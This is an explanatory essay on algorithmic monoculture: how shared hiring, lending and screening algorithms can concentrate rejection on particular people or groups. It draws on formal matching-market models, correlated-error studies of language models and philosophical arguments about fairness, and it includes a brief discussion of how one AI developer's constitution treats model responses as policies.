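# Identical AI decision rules at scale and the concentration of risk on particular groups

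## How one rule copied many times can burden one group

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. A program may screen job applications or score a borrower's chance of repaying a loan. Many organisations buy these programs from the same few companies, so one program can make the same kind of decision millions of times. Even if a program treats each person defensibly, it might leave one group much worse off once everybody uses it, and nobody could discover this by examining decisions one at a time.

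A *decision rule*, or policy, is how a system turns information about a person or a request into an outcome. A person may have written the rule, such as a college degree requirement, or the system may have learned it from past data in training. The *vendor* is the company that builds the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it to decide about people. One vendor can have hundreds of deployers, and each deployer knows only its own applicants.

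The term *algorithmic monoculture* is an analogy with farming, where a single pathogen can attack a whole crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use it to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They warn that particular applicants could be "locked out of the market". In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the term to cover systems that are merely similar, for instance because they were trained on the same data. The wider sense fits the industry better, since a vendor may adjust its product for each client. The industry is still concentrated. In 2021, one vendor of hiring software, HireVue, counted 700 companies as customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

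A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get the good outcome, here an interview. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Under the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign but does not by itself prove anything unlawful.

Suppose two groups of 100,000 applicants, A and B, all apply to the same ten employers. Each employer rejects 40% of group A and 50% of group B, so the selection rates are 60% and 50%, the impact ratio is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and all ten employers pass the four-fifths rule. The example is invented and leaves out nearly everything about real hiring, but it helps separate three easily confused mechanisms, each of which needs its own evidence: a small gap repeated over very many decisions, errors that affect the same people each time, and burdens that fall on people who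 already have others.

### A small gap, repeated

On average, a member of group A gets six interviews from ten applications and a member of group B gets five. In total, group A gets 600,000 interviews and group B gets 500,000. Each employer's own records show a gap of 10,000. Finding the full gap of 100,000 requires adding up the records of all ten employers, and no single employer has all of those records.

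When more employers use the same rule, the total harm grows but the impact ratio stays the same. The ratio is 0.83 whether one employer uses the rule or ten do, so a regulator who watches only the ratio will see no new reason to act. Ten hiring managers with the same mild prejudice would produce the same totals without software.

A copied rule changes how much employers vary. Human recruiters are not all equally prejudiced. Bommasani and colleagues cite a field study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant from the disfavoured group can therefore do better by trying a different firm. If every firm runs the same rule with the same hiring criteria, the gap between groups is the same size wherever the applicant goes.

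Combining decisions across jobs can hide a disparity as well as reveal one. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind a large study of hiring software, gave the example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs. The average looks balanced even though the group has trouble getting into finance. US employment law tests for adverse impact one position at a time because, Bana explained, employers hire that way. Disparities should therefore be measured both within each position and across all the employers that use the rule, since a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other.

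### The same people each time

*Systemic rejection* happens when every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. The *independence baseline* is the rate of systemic rejection that would follow if each decision-maker decided independently at its actual rejection rate. If each of the ten employers rejects 40% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, the baseline is 0.4¹⁰ for group A, or about 10 in 100,000, and 0.5¹⁰ for group B, or about 98 in 100,000.

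At the other extreme, all ten employers use the same rule and give it the same information. An applicant who fails at one employer fails at all ten, and the figures become 40,000 and 50,000. In cases between the extremes, the ten employers use a few different rules among them.

| Separate rules among the ten employers | Group A, rejections at all ten (per 100,000) | Group B, rejections at all ten (per 100,000) | B divided by A | Gap in people |
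|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 97.7 | 9.3 | 87 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 3.1 | 2,101 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 25,000 | 1.6 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 1.25 | 10,000 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. Going from ten rules to one reduces how much likelier a member of B is than a member of A to get no interview at all, from 9.3 times as likely to 1.25 times, but it makes the gap in the number of people affected more than a hundred times larger. The ratio for a rare event can be very large even when hardly anyone is affected, as in the top row. The count is the better guide to how many people the disparity shuts out. But because the two measures give opposite answers about which arrangement is more equal, reporting only one of them in effect decides the question.

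Each employer's impact ratio is also 0.83 in every row, so an audit of one employer cannot distinguish the rows. The average number of interviews is the same too. With a single rule, 60,000 members of group A get ten interviews each and 40,000 get none, for the same total of 600,000 as before. The shared rule concentrates the rejections without adding any, and if the number of jobs is fixed, a person rejected everywhere leaves a place for somebody else. It also leaves people in both groups with no interviews. Of the 50,000 members of group B who get none, 40,000 would get none even at group A's rejection rate, so the difference between the groups accounts for only the other 10,000.

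Bommasani and colleagues use the term *outcome homogenization* for particular individuals or groups getting only bad outcomes from all the decision-makers they deal with. To isolate the effect of rejecting the same people repeatedly, they divide the observed rate of systemic rejection by the independence baseline. A result of 1 means there is no more systemic rejection than the separate rejection rates predict. Suppose groups A and B make up the whole pool. The average rejection rate is 45%, so the baseline is 0.45¹⁰, or about 34 in 100,000. With ten separate rules, the observed rate is about 54 in 100,000 and the measure is 1.6. It is above 1 even though no employer copies another, because all ten rules reject group B more often. With one shared rule, the observed rate is 45,000 in 100,000 and the measure is about 1,300.

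They also define a version for groups, which uses each group's average rejection rate at each employer and ignores who the individuals are. In the example it is 1.6 whether the employers use ten rules or one. It detects a bias that the employers share, but not that under one rule the same 90,000 people (40,000 from A and 50,000 from B) fail every time. Data on group averages can therefore show that all employers disfavour a group, but not that they all reject the same members of it.

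Independence is a baseline, and employers' decisions might depart from it for good reasons. Some applicants ought to be rejected everywhere, such as the would-be lawyers Bommasani and colleagues mention who have not passed the bar exam. Recruiters at different firms may also want the same skills. Still, Bana told Smith that the assumption of independence predicted the rate of systemic rejection very accurately when the research team examined an earlier study, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. This is only some support for the baseline, because applications that researchers compose probably differ from each other less than real people's do, which would make independence easier to find.

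Real markets do not match the bottom row either. In practice, the effect depends on how strongly non-identical systems are linked by *correlated errors*, mistakes that different decision-makers tend to make about the same people. Bommasani and colleagues tested this on three standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the adaptation method.

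In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Shared architecture and a shared provider both raised the correlation, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed. If that carries over to screening people, an employer who switches to another good vendor may gain less independence than expected. The errors would not necessarily fall on one group, because models can misjudge the same people without those people having anything else in common.

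Copies of one model are even harder to separate. *The Same Dice*, a small experiment on the little-known website Artificial Wasteland, asked forty fresh copies of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100, and all forty answered 37. When told to choose a number that few of the others would choose, 18 of the forty chose 60, because they had all derived it from the same identifier in their surroundings. When each copy had a private token, the answers spread out about as well as dice rolls. Picking numbers is very different from judging people, so this is an illustration and not evidence about hiring. It does show that telling copies to differ will not help if they all have only the same information to work from.

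### Burdens on people who already carry others

Rejection harms some people more than others, which the comparison so far has not counted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of group A and 30% of group B have no savings, and that within each group people with and without savings are rejected at the same rate. Under the single shared rule, 4,000 members of A and 15,000 members of B have neither an interview nor savings. The ratio of B to A is 3.75 for this worst outcome, compared with 1.25 for systemic rejection alone. The employers' impact ratio remains 0.83. An employer's hiring records would not show the difference, because employers do not ask applicants about their savings.

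Environmental regulators use the term *cumulative burden* for the total that matters here, the harm a group bears from many sources together. It includes the conditions that make the group more vulnerable to each new source.

A rule can also reject people because of a hardship they already face. Pymetrics, the vendor whose data Bana and colleagues studied, has applicants play short computer games instead of submitting a CV. One game measures tolerance for risk by having the player pop balloons. In an interview with Smith, Bana repeated a friend's remark that risk aversion looks very different for a person at the poverty line than for one who has never missed a meal. If a model marks applicants down for caution, and poverty makes people cautious, the model will reject people partly for being poor, even without income data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the interview claimed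 to have tested it, and Bana said the study has no causal evidence. If it is right, the savings example could understate the harm, since it assumed that hardship and rejection were unrelated within each group.

### What one developer has written about copies

A chat assistant also makes many millions of decisions about whether to answer a question and how fully. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, treats this as a matter of decision rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. It proposes a thought experiment in which 1,000 users send the same message, asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. A few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so the model should probably answer.

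Anthropic concludes from this that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Claude should look for the best response to everyone who might plausibly be sending that message in that context, which can differ from the response most of them deserve. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the help, and others are harmless enough to do even if most people asking have bad intentions.

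The web edition of *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, notes that because Claude operates at scale, its errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one person's. The passage gives this as a reason for Claude to hesitate to act on its own initiative, for example when it discovers what looks like fraud by the business it is working for, and does not discuss fairness between groups. Elsewhere, the document lists considerations that add weight to a possible harm, including how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. These two correspond fairly closely to the repetition of a rule and the existing burdens on a group.

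The constitution is a statement of intentions, and Anthropic says that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not behave as the document describes. The thought experiment also adds up benefits and harms over all 1,000 senders without taking into account who they are. If a cautious refusal prevents a rare disaster and slightly burdens each honest asker, it would come out equally well on that sum even if nearly all the honest askers belonged to one group. The constitution separately lists equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values for the model to weigh, but a model that answers one conversation at a time has no count of whom it has already refused.

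## What formal models say about shared algorithms

The arithmetic so far largely left out competition for jobs. Several computer scientists have built hiring models that include it. Their findings are more favorable to shared algorithms than the ten-employer example, but most of the results depend on the number of jobs being fixed.

### Two firms and one better ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan start with two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither firm can observe. Each firm chooses to rank the candidates using either its own recruiter or a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and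 the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the pool has one outstanding candidate and several hundred ordinary ones. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time, and the algorithm does so 85% of the time. When a ranking misses the outstanding candidate, they land at a random place in the long list, where neither firm is likely to reach them.

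| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Firm 2's chance | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. If its rival uses a recruiter, the algorithm raises its chance from 45.5% to 55.25%, and if its rival uses the algorithm, from 40.25% to 42.5%. So both firms adopt it, and each ends up at 42.5%, below the 45.5% it would have had if neither had adopted it. This happens because the firm that hires second repeats the first firm's mistake when they share an algorithm, whereas a separate recruiter would judge the candidates independently and often find a person the first firm overlooked.

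Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both adopt, even though their hires would be better on average if both used recruiters. The first condition, a preference for the first position, is that when two equally accurate ranked lists disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is still better, on average, than the next person on the same list. This makes a separately produced list valuable to the firm that hires second. The second condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate list, because the rival is more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

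In the proof, an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as a recruiter and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because independence has value and the algorithm is no more accurate. The firm becomes indifferent when the gain in accuracy exactly offsets the lost independence. At that point, it would do better still if its rival also went back to a recruiter, because it would face weaker competition. The same is true of the rival, so both firms would be better off if both used recruiters than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly, both firms strictly prefer it, even though they would still be better off if both used recruiters.

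The loss in these models is usually small. In a case with three candidates, it was about 4% of the total value of the people hired. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. The loss disappears under some assumptions about ranking errors, or if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the invented example, the shared algorithm would beat two recruiters if it were right more than 91% of the time.

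Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when every firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. The proof considers the people firms would hire under the best arrangement. If other firms have already hired people who make up at least half of that group's value, the firms together already have half the best total. If not, at least half the value is still available to firms that switch to the ranking they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

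This limit applies when, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if rankings can violate this condition without restriction, the loss has no upper bound. A ranking that regularly places stronger members of one group below weaker members of another violates it. The limit is therefore least reassuring for the kind of error that would burden a group.

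### Many firms and a fixed number of jobs

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study what happens to applicants as well as the quality of hires, which mainly concerns employers. Their model has many firms, and both firms and applicants have preferences. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. For a given applicant, this error is the same at every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and firms fill every job.

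Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a *stable matching*, an assignment in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In their model, this means that all firms share one cutoff score, each firm makes an offer to everyone it scores above the cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best. The cutoff is the score at which the number of people with at least one offer equals the number of jobs.

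Under monoculture, an applicant has one score, which clears the cutoff at every employer or at none. Under polyculture, an applicant has a separate score from each employer and needs only one to clear the cutoff. If the cutoff stayed the same, these extra chances would leave more people with offers than there are jobs, so the cutoff is higher under polyculture. The same number of people end up jobless either way, but a shared algorithm changes which people they are.

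In one market that Peng and Garg simulate, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs. Applicants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scoring errors evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. When all firms share one score, the cutoff for getting a job is 0.5. When very many firms score applicants independently, nearly everyone gets an error close to +0.5 from some firm, so the cutoff rises towards 1.0 and almost nobody with a true value below 0.5 can reach it. The table shows the consequences for two applicants.

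| Applicant's true value | Any job, shared score | First-choice job, shared score | Any job, many independent scores | First-choice job, many independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 70% | nearly 100% | about 20% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

Employers as a whole do better with independent scores, because they hire the stronger half of the pool almost without error. With a shared score, every applicant who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can take their favourite, so successful applicants are better placed than they would be with independent scores. But the stronger applicant in the table has a 30% chance of getting no offer with a shared score, compared with almost no chance with independent scores.

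Picking people by their best score works well, even though that score is often a lucky one. Peng and Garg compare two applicants, Alice and Bob. Alice is better, but Bob has a 25% chance of outscoring her on any one evaluation. After enough evaluations, both have had about as much luck as anyone can have, so Alice's best score is almost certain to be higher.

That reasoning assumes that very large errors are rare. Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that the result reverses when such errors are fairly common. An applicant's highest score then mostly reflects luck, and as the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a place becomes the same regardless of their true value. Independent evaluators can therefore choose almost perfectly or no better than a lottery, depending on the kind of errors they make, and nobody has established which kind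 real recruiters make.

Poorer applicants also have a reason to prefer a shared algorithm in Peng and Garg's 2023 model. Extra applications give an applicant more chances at a lucky score under polyculture, but they do not help under monoculture. Wealthier applicants can often apply more widely. In US college admissions, students who sent fifteen or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

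Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models score real CVs against job descriptions. They first let every firm interview the top quarter of applicants for the same post, with no limit on jobs. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. They then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. As predicted, applicants who got jobs liked them best when all firms used one model. Sending 30 applications instead of one about doubled an applicant's chance of a job in that market, but multiplied it by about seven when firms ranked people at random.

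The prediction about employers was only partly correct. Of the arrangements that used language models, using a single randomly chosen model was worst at placing the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Using the newest model from each company was best, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed their tendency to agree with each other more than randomly selected models did. The test used a small set of CVs and treated a subjective human rating as the truth, so it is better evidence that the predicted mechanisms operate than of how large their effects are.

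### Who ends up without a job

Even if the number of jobless people is fixed, a shared algorithm could concentrate joblessness on one group. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that there is no general reason to expect this.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, compete for one job at each of two firms, and nobody knows anything about how the firms rank people. A shared algorithm could rank the three in six orders. C goes jobless in the two orders where C comes last, a chance of one in three. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of orders, and C goes jobless in 12 of them, again one in three.

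Separate algorithms can leave C jobless even if neither ranks C last. If one firm ranks the candidates A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, although C came second on both lists. Under a shared algorithm, the candidate who comes second gets the second firm's job. Many people overlook this case when they expect separate algorithms to protect C because it seems unlikely that both would rank C last.

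The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, and ten of the candidates belong to a particular group. Behind what Hedden and Raghavan call a veil of ignorance, any ranking of the candidates is as likely as any other, so every set of ten people is equally likely to be the ten without jobs. The chance that all ten members of the group end up without jobs is about 1 in 17 trillion, whether the jobs are filled using one algorithm or ninety.

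Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. Suppose each one ranks all members of some group at the bottom, though the group varies between algorithms. A shared algorithm is then certain to shut out a whole group, while separate ones might leave every group with at least one member employed. If instead no available algorithm is that biased, a shared algorithm cannot shut out a whole group, but separate ones still might, through an unlucky combination of rankings. Hedden and Raghavan find neither assumption obviously more realistic.

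These cases concern the extreme event that every member of a group is jobless, but a group can be much worse off without that happening. Adding a moderate bias to Peng and Garg's simulated market gives a more useful comparison of shared and independent scores. If the applicants form two equal groups with the same spread of true values, and every firm's score is 0.1 too low for members of group B, then about 55% of group A and 45% of group B get jobs. This is true whether the firms share one score or make many independent ones, because independent scores cancel out random errors but not an error that all firms make in the same direction.

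The result is different if half the firms mark down group A and the other half mark down group B. With independent scores, both groups do equally well, because each gets its best scores from the firms that do not mark it down. With one shared algorithm, whichever group it marks down faces the 55-to-45 gap at every firm. Using different algorithms protects a group only to the extent that the firms' biases differ. If accurate models share biases as they share errors, buying from several vendors will give little protection.

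A group can also be disadvantaged even when no firm's ranking is biased. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) examines groups whose scores agree to different degrees across colleges. Suppose two colleges each make offers to 40% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. For group 1 the colleges' decisions are independent, so 1 − 0.6² = 64% get at least one offer. For group 2 the colleges always agree, so only 40% do. An audit of either college alone would find equal offer rates. The paper notes that such a difference in agreement can arise if groups take standardised tests at different rates. A shared algorithm could have the same effect if it decided about one group while people judged the other individually.

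Hedden and Raghavan's other main argument is that one algorithm can reproduce whatever many algorithms achieve. A vendor could at least simulate the separate firms and copy the result, and it could also combine all their scores into a single *ensemble* score. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged the firms' scores hired the best people, separate algorithms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did clearly worse than both. The ensemble did best because it used all the available information in every decision, whereas each separate firm used only its own.

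They doubt that such an ensemble is practical, since building it would mean collecting the judgement of every recruiter the algorithm was supposed to replace. It would also inherit any bias that all its components share. Still, they point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in a single ranking than in the combined effect of many rankings and the order in which firms hire.

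### When firms chase the same people

The claim that the number of jobs is fixed assumes that firms keep making offers until every place is full, as they in effect do in a stable matching. Real firms have limited time for interviews, so if they all interview the same people, some jobs may stay empty.

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that all see the same score for each applicant, which is the chance that the applicant would pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the pool and makes an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers accepts one at random, so the other firms have wasted an interview.

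In one example, two firms can each interview 20% of the applicants. Scores, which give the chance of passing an interview, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant who passes one firm's interview would also pass the other's. If both firms interview the top 20%, they hire about 18% of the pool. If they divide the top 40% between them, they hire about 32%, which in a pool of 1,000 people is 140 more hires from the same number of interviews. The gain from spreading out is largest when there are many firms and each has little capacity. In the limit of very small capacity, it multiplies hiring by the number of firms.

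Self-interest could produce this better result. A firm does better to interview an applicant with a score of 0.7 whom nobody else is pursuing than one with a score of 0.9 whom both firms want, and Baek and colleagues show that when firms respond to each other in this way, hiring comes close to the maximum. But a firm cannot see whom its rivals are interviewing, and learning from experience is slow. If 10% of interviews led to a hire in one group of applicants and 15% in another, a firm would need about 162 interviews in each group to have a 90% chance of identifying the better one. Baek and colleagues conclude that the hiring platform would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

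Their model allows only one round of interviews, which exaggerates the problem, because real firms that fail to hire can go back to the pool. They expect real hiring to fall somewhere between their model and a stable matching, and they cite earlier evidence that algorithmic recommendations can help employers fill jobs. Congestion is the main way in which a shared algorithm could reduce the number of people employed as well as change who they are, though Hedden and Raghavan treat it as a small caveat. The people who lose most are those just below the top (scores from 0.6 to 0.8 in the example), whom nobody interviews. A group whose scores are a little too low would be over-represented among them.

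*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses hiring records to examine, from the applicants' side, how often the same people are rejected everywhere. Counting rejections can't settle the moral question of whether people have a claim to a fair chance as well as a fair share of jobs.

### Outcomes without a fixed number of places

An outcome is *rationed* when the number of good results is fixed, so that one person's gain is another's loss. Jobs and college places are roughly like this. Hedden and Raghavan extend the idea to lending, arguing that lenders have a fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. Lending fits less well, since a lender that finds more creditworthy customers can often raise more money.

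Many automated decisions have no fixed limit on how many people can receive a favourable outcome. A bank could clear an honest customer it wrongly flagged for fraud without flagging anybody else. An insurer could pay a claim it wrongly denied, and a chat assistant could answer a question it wrongly refused, without taking anything from another patient or user. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their counting argument does not cover such cases. In their example, every film awards show could honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more actors than separate rankings would. Peng and Garg also acknowledge that not every field has a fixed capacity.

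The arithmetic of the ten-employer example applies directly to outcomes like these. Suppose a million honest people each try to open an account at five banks, and each bank wrongly flags 5% of them. If the banks share one fraud model, 50,000 people cannot open an account at any of the five. If the banks' errors are independent, the expected number is less than one (0.05⁵ of a million). In Peng and Garg's job market, a cutoff adjusts to bring the two figures together, but that doesn't happen here because the banks have no fixed number of accounts to fill.

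Both cases produce 250,000 wrong flags. With independent errors, they fall on about 226,000 different people, most of whom need only try another bank. Spreading the flags over more people could be worse than concentrating them if a single flag does serious harm, such as by freezing somebody's wages, but concentration is much worse if the main harm is having nowhere else to go. The argument for variety is therefore strongest where people can easily try again.

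People often cannot apply elsewhere after a rejection. A patient whose insurer denies a claim has no second insurer to send it to, so it doesn't help with that claim if other insurers make different errors. Sharing an algorithm still matters because it determines which patients bear the errors. If each insurer's system makes mistakes about a different illness, the errors are spread across patients with many conditions, and some of them can move to a better insurer later. If all insurers buy a system that makes mistakes about the same illness, everyone with that illness is exposed to those mistakes whichever insurer they choose.

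Budgets can turn an unrationed outcome into a rationed one. If a benefits agency has staff to investigate exactly 1,000 suspected frauds a year and always does so, removing one innocent claimant from the list means someone else is investigated instead. The number of investigations is then fixed, like the number of jobs in Peng and Garg's model, so correcting a bias against one group shifts part of the burden to others. If the agency instead investigates everyone above a set score, correcting the bias reduces the total number of investigations.

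## Whether a defensible rule becomes unfair when everyone uses it

The number of people who end up without a job does not settle whether any of them has a fair complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether being rejected by every employer under the same rule is worse than being rejected by every employer under different rules, and about what would make it worse.

### An arbitrary rule at one firm and across a sector

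*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) begins with a single employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but Creel and Hellman argue that it need not wrong anyone it excludes.

Creel and Hellman ask what "arbitrary" could mean in a complaint about an algorithm. The most plausible meaning is that the rule serves the employer's own goals badly, since an algorithm consists of rules and so can't be arbitrary in the sense of "not bound by rules". Every rule makes some mistakes, so the test has to be how well it does over all applicants, given the evidence the employer had. But then the rejected applicant is claiming that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. An employer does wrong an applicant if it breaks a promise about the criteria or rejects her because of her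 race, but arbitrariness isn't what makes either act wrong. Using race is wrong even if it helps the employer predict something it cares about.

Machine learning easily produces arbitrary rules. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to detect pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which a mobile scanner stamped on its images. Patients scanned on the way to hospital were more likely to have pneumonia, so the system worked until other hospitals tried it. They also imagine a hiring system trained on data in which the few Williams College graduates all happened to be bad employees. The system would then score every later Williams graduate lower.

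A Williams graduate loses one job if a single employer uses this system, but most of the job market if most employers use it or train their own systems on the same data. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and a stronger one the more of the sector the exclusion covers and the more important the opportunity is. An arbitrary rule has no justification. Employers' interest in good staff gives some justification for an accurate rule, but even that may be too weak to justify shutting somebody out of a whole line of work.

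The argument applies even if the rule shuts out only one person, and even if it passes every statistical test of fairness between groups. Its weak point is the claim that broad exclusion is bad in itself. Creel and Hellman list several moral theories that would support this claim, but they say defending it would take at least another article.

The argument that a shared rule is unfair is most persuasive when the people it shuts out are as qualified as those it selects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One program accepts all of them except Juan, and another accepts all of them except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so an individual employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer happens to buy the first program, Juan is shut out for no good reason, and employers would lose almost nothing by preventing this.

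### What the people shut out could reject

Creel has since based the objection on contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which asks whether anyone affected by an arrangement could reasonably reject it. According to Hedden and Raghavan's summary of her unpublished manuscript, she argues that people who suffer systemic rejection could reasonably reject monoculture if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce systemic rejection instead of moving it to other people. The alternative she prefers is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

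The condition about moving the harm is hard to meet if the number of jobs is fixed, so Creel's argument concerns an earlier stage, when software decides which applications a human will consider. In an invented case, 100 people apply to five firms, each with one job and time to interview 20 people. If the firms share a screening program, the same 20 people get five interviews each and the other 80 get none. If the firms use five independent, equally strict programs, about 67 people get at least one interview, though five people get jobs either way.

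Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the screening is worth little to someone who does not get the job. They also reject the idea that people the software screens out never had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of the championship when the season began. They concede that an interview can provide practice and confidence, and that human consideration might have some value of its own.

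This reply is convincing about the people who are considered and then turned down, but less so about who gets hired. Recruiters may be able to spot some of the software's mistakes, but if every firm uses the same program, no recruiter sees the good applicants it wrongly rejects. With separate programs, some recruiter would probably read their applications. Hiring one of these applicants means not hiring someone else, but contractualism involves comparing individuals' complaints, not just adding up gains and losses. A person whom every firm rejects because of a quirk seems to have a stronger complaint than one who gets two interviews instead of five. Hedden and Raghavan avoid the issue by modelling fully automatic hiring, reasoning that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

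The complaint would be stronger if the same people lost year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm makes this more likely, because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance. They also show that separate algorithms can keep rejecting the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top candidate. B gets no job, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is rejected again. The example shows only that this can happen, and we would need hiring records to find out how often it does.

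They also consider the worry that a shared algorithm leaves people unable to improve their prospects by their own effort. In their view, this is true only of a crude algorithm that relies on traits nobody can change. The opposite worry is that with one shared algorithm, a trick that raises a score without raising ability works everywhere. Separate algorithms do not remove the incentive to use such tricks, since an applicant can pick one firm and game its system. They conclude that considerations of agency do not clearly favour either shared or separate algorithms.

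That conclusion assumes that applicants can find out what the algorithm rewards. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil tells in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Employers repeatedly rejected Behm before he learned that they all used the same algorithm. It seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition, so hard work would not have helped him.

### Bottlenecks

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) frame the objection around the structure of opportunities. They borrow Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach the things they value. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects and the more strictly it controls them. It is more legitimate the better its owners can justify it.

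Jain and colleagues illustrate the difference between a bottleneck's legitimacy and its severity with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Warriors receive all of a society's wealth and esteem, and a contest at the age of sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children usually win because they have better food and training. If the society gave every child the same training from birth, the contest would be fair, but a child with a gift for writing or craftsmanship would still have no way to succeed. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck can call for action even if it is perfectly legitimate. As a real example of a pervasive bottleneck, they report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same résumé-screening service. That figure does not show how strict the bottleneck is, because employers may set the service up differently.

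Under their theory, a shared algorithm is not wrong in itself. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year, and they count this as enough pluralism of opportunity. They value having several vendors or criteria only if it gives more kinds of people access to opportunities. They are therefore close to Hedden and Raghavan, who also judge a system by who gets what. The main remaining difference is that Fishkin wants society to create more kinds of valued role, while Hedden and Raghavan ask how to fill a given number of jobs.

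The bottleneck argument also applies to groups. Jain and colleagues draw on Benjamin Eidelson's idea of *patterned inequality*. If past disadvantage makes members of a group less likely to succeed, a system that allocates opportunities by predicted success will keep widening the gap, even if it treats no individual unfairly. Every employer could defend such a rule as accurate, even though its accuracy produces the pattern.

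### Whether people are owed a chance

Both sides appeal to John Broome's theory of fairness, published in 1990. Broome distinguishes a person's *claim* to a good, which is a reason owed to her, from other reasons to give it to her. In his theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, which cannot be divided, Broome recommends a lottery. The loser still gets a chance at the kidney, which he calls "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim.

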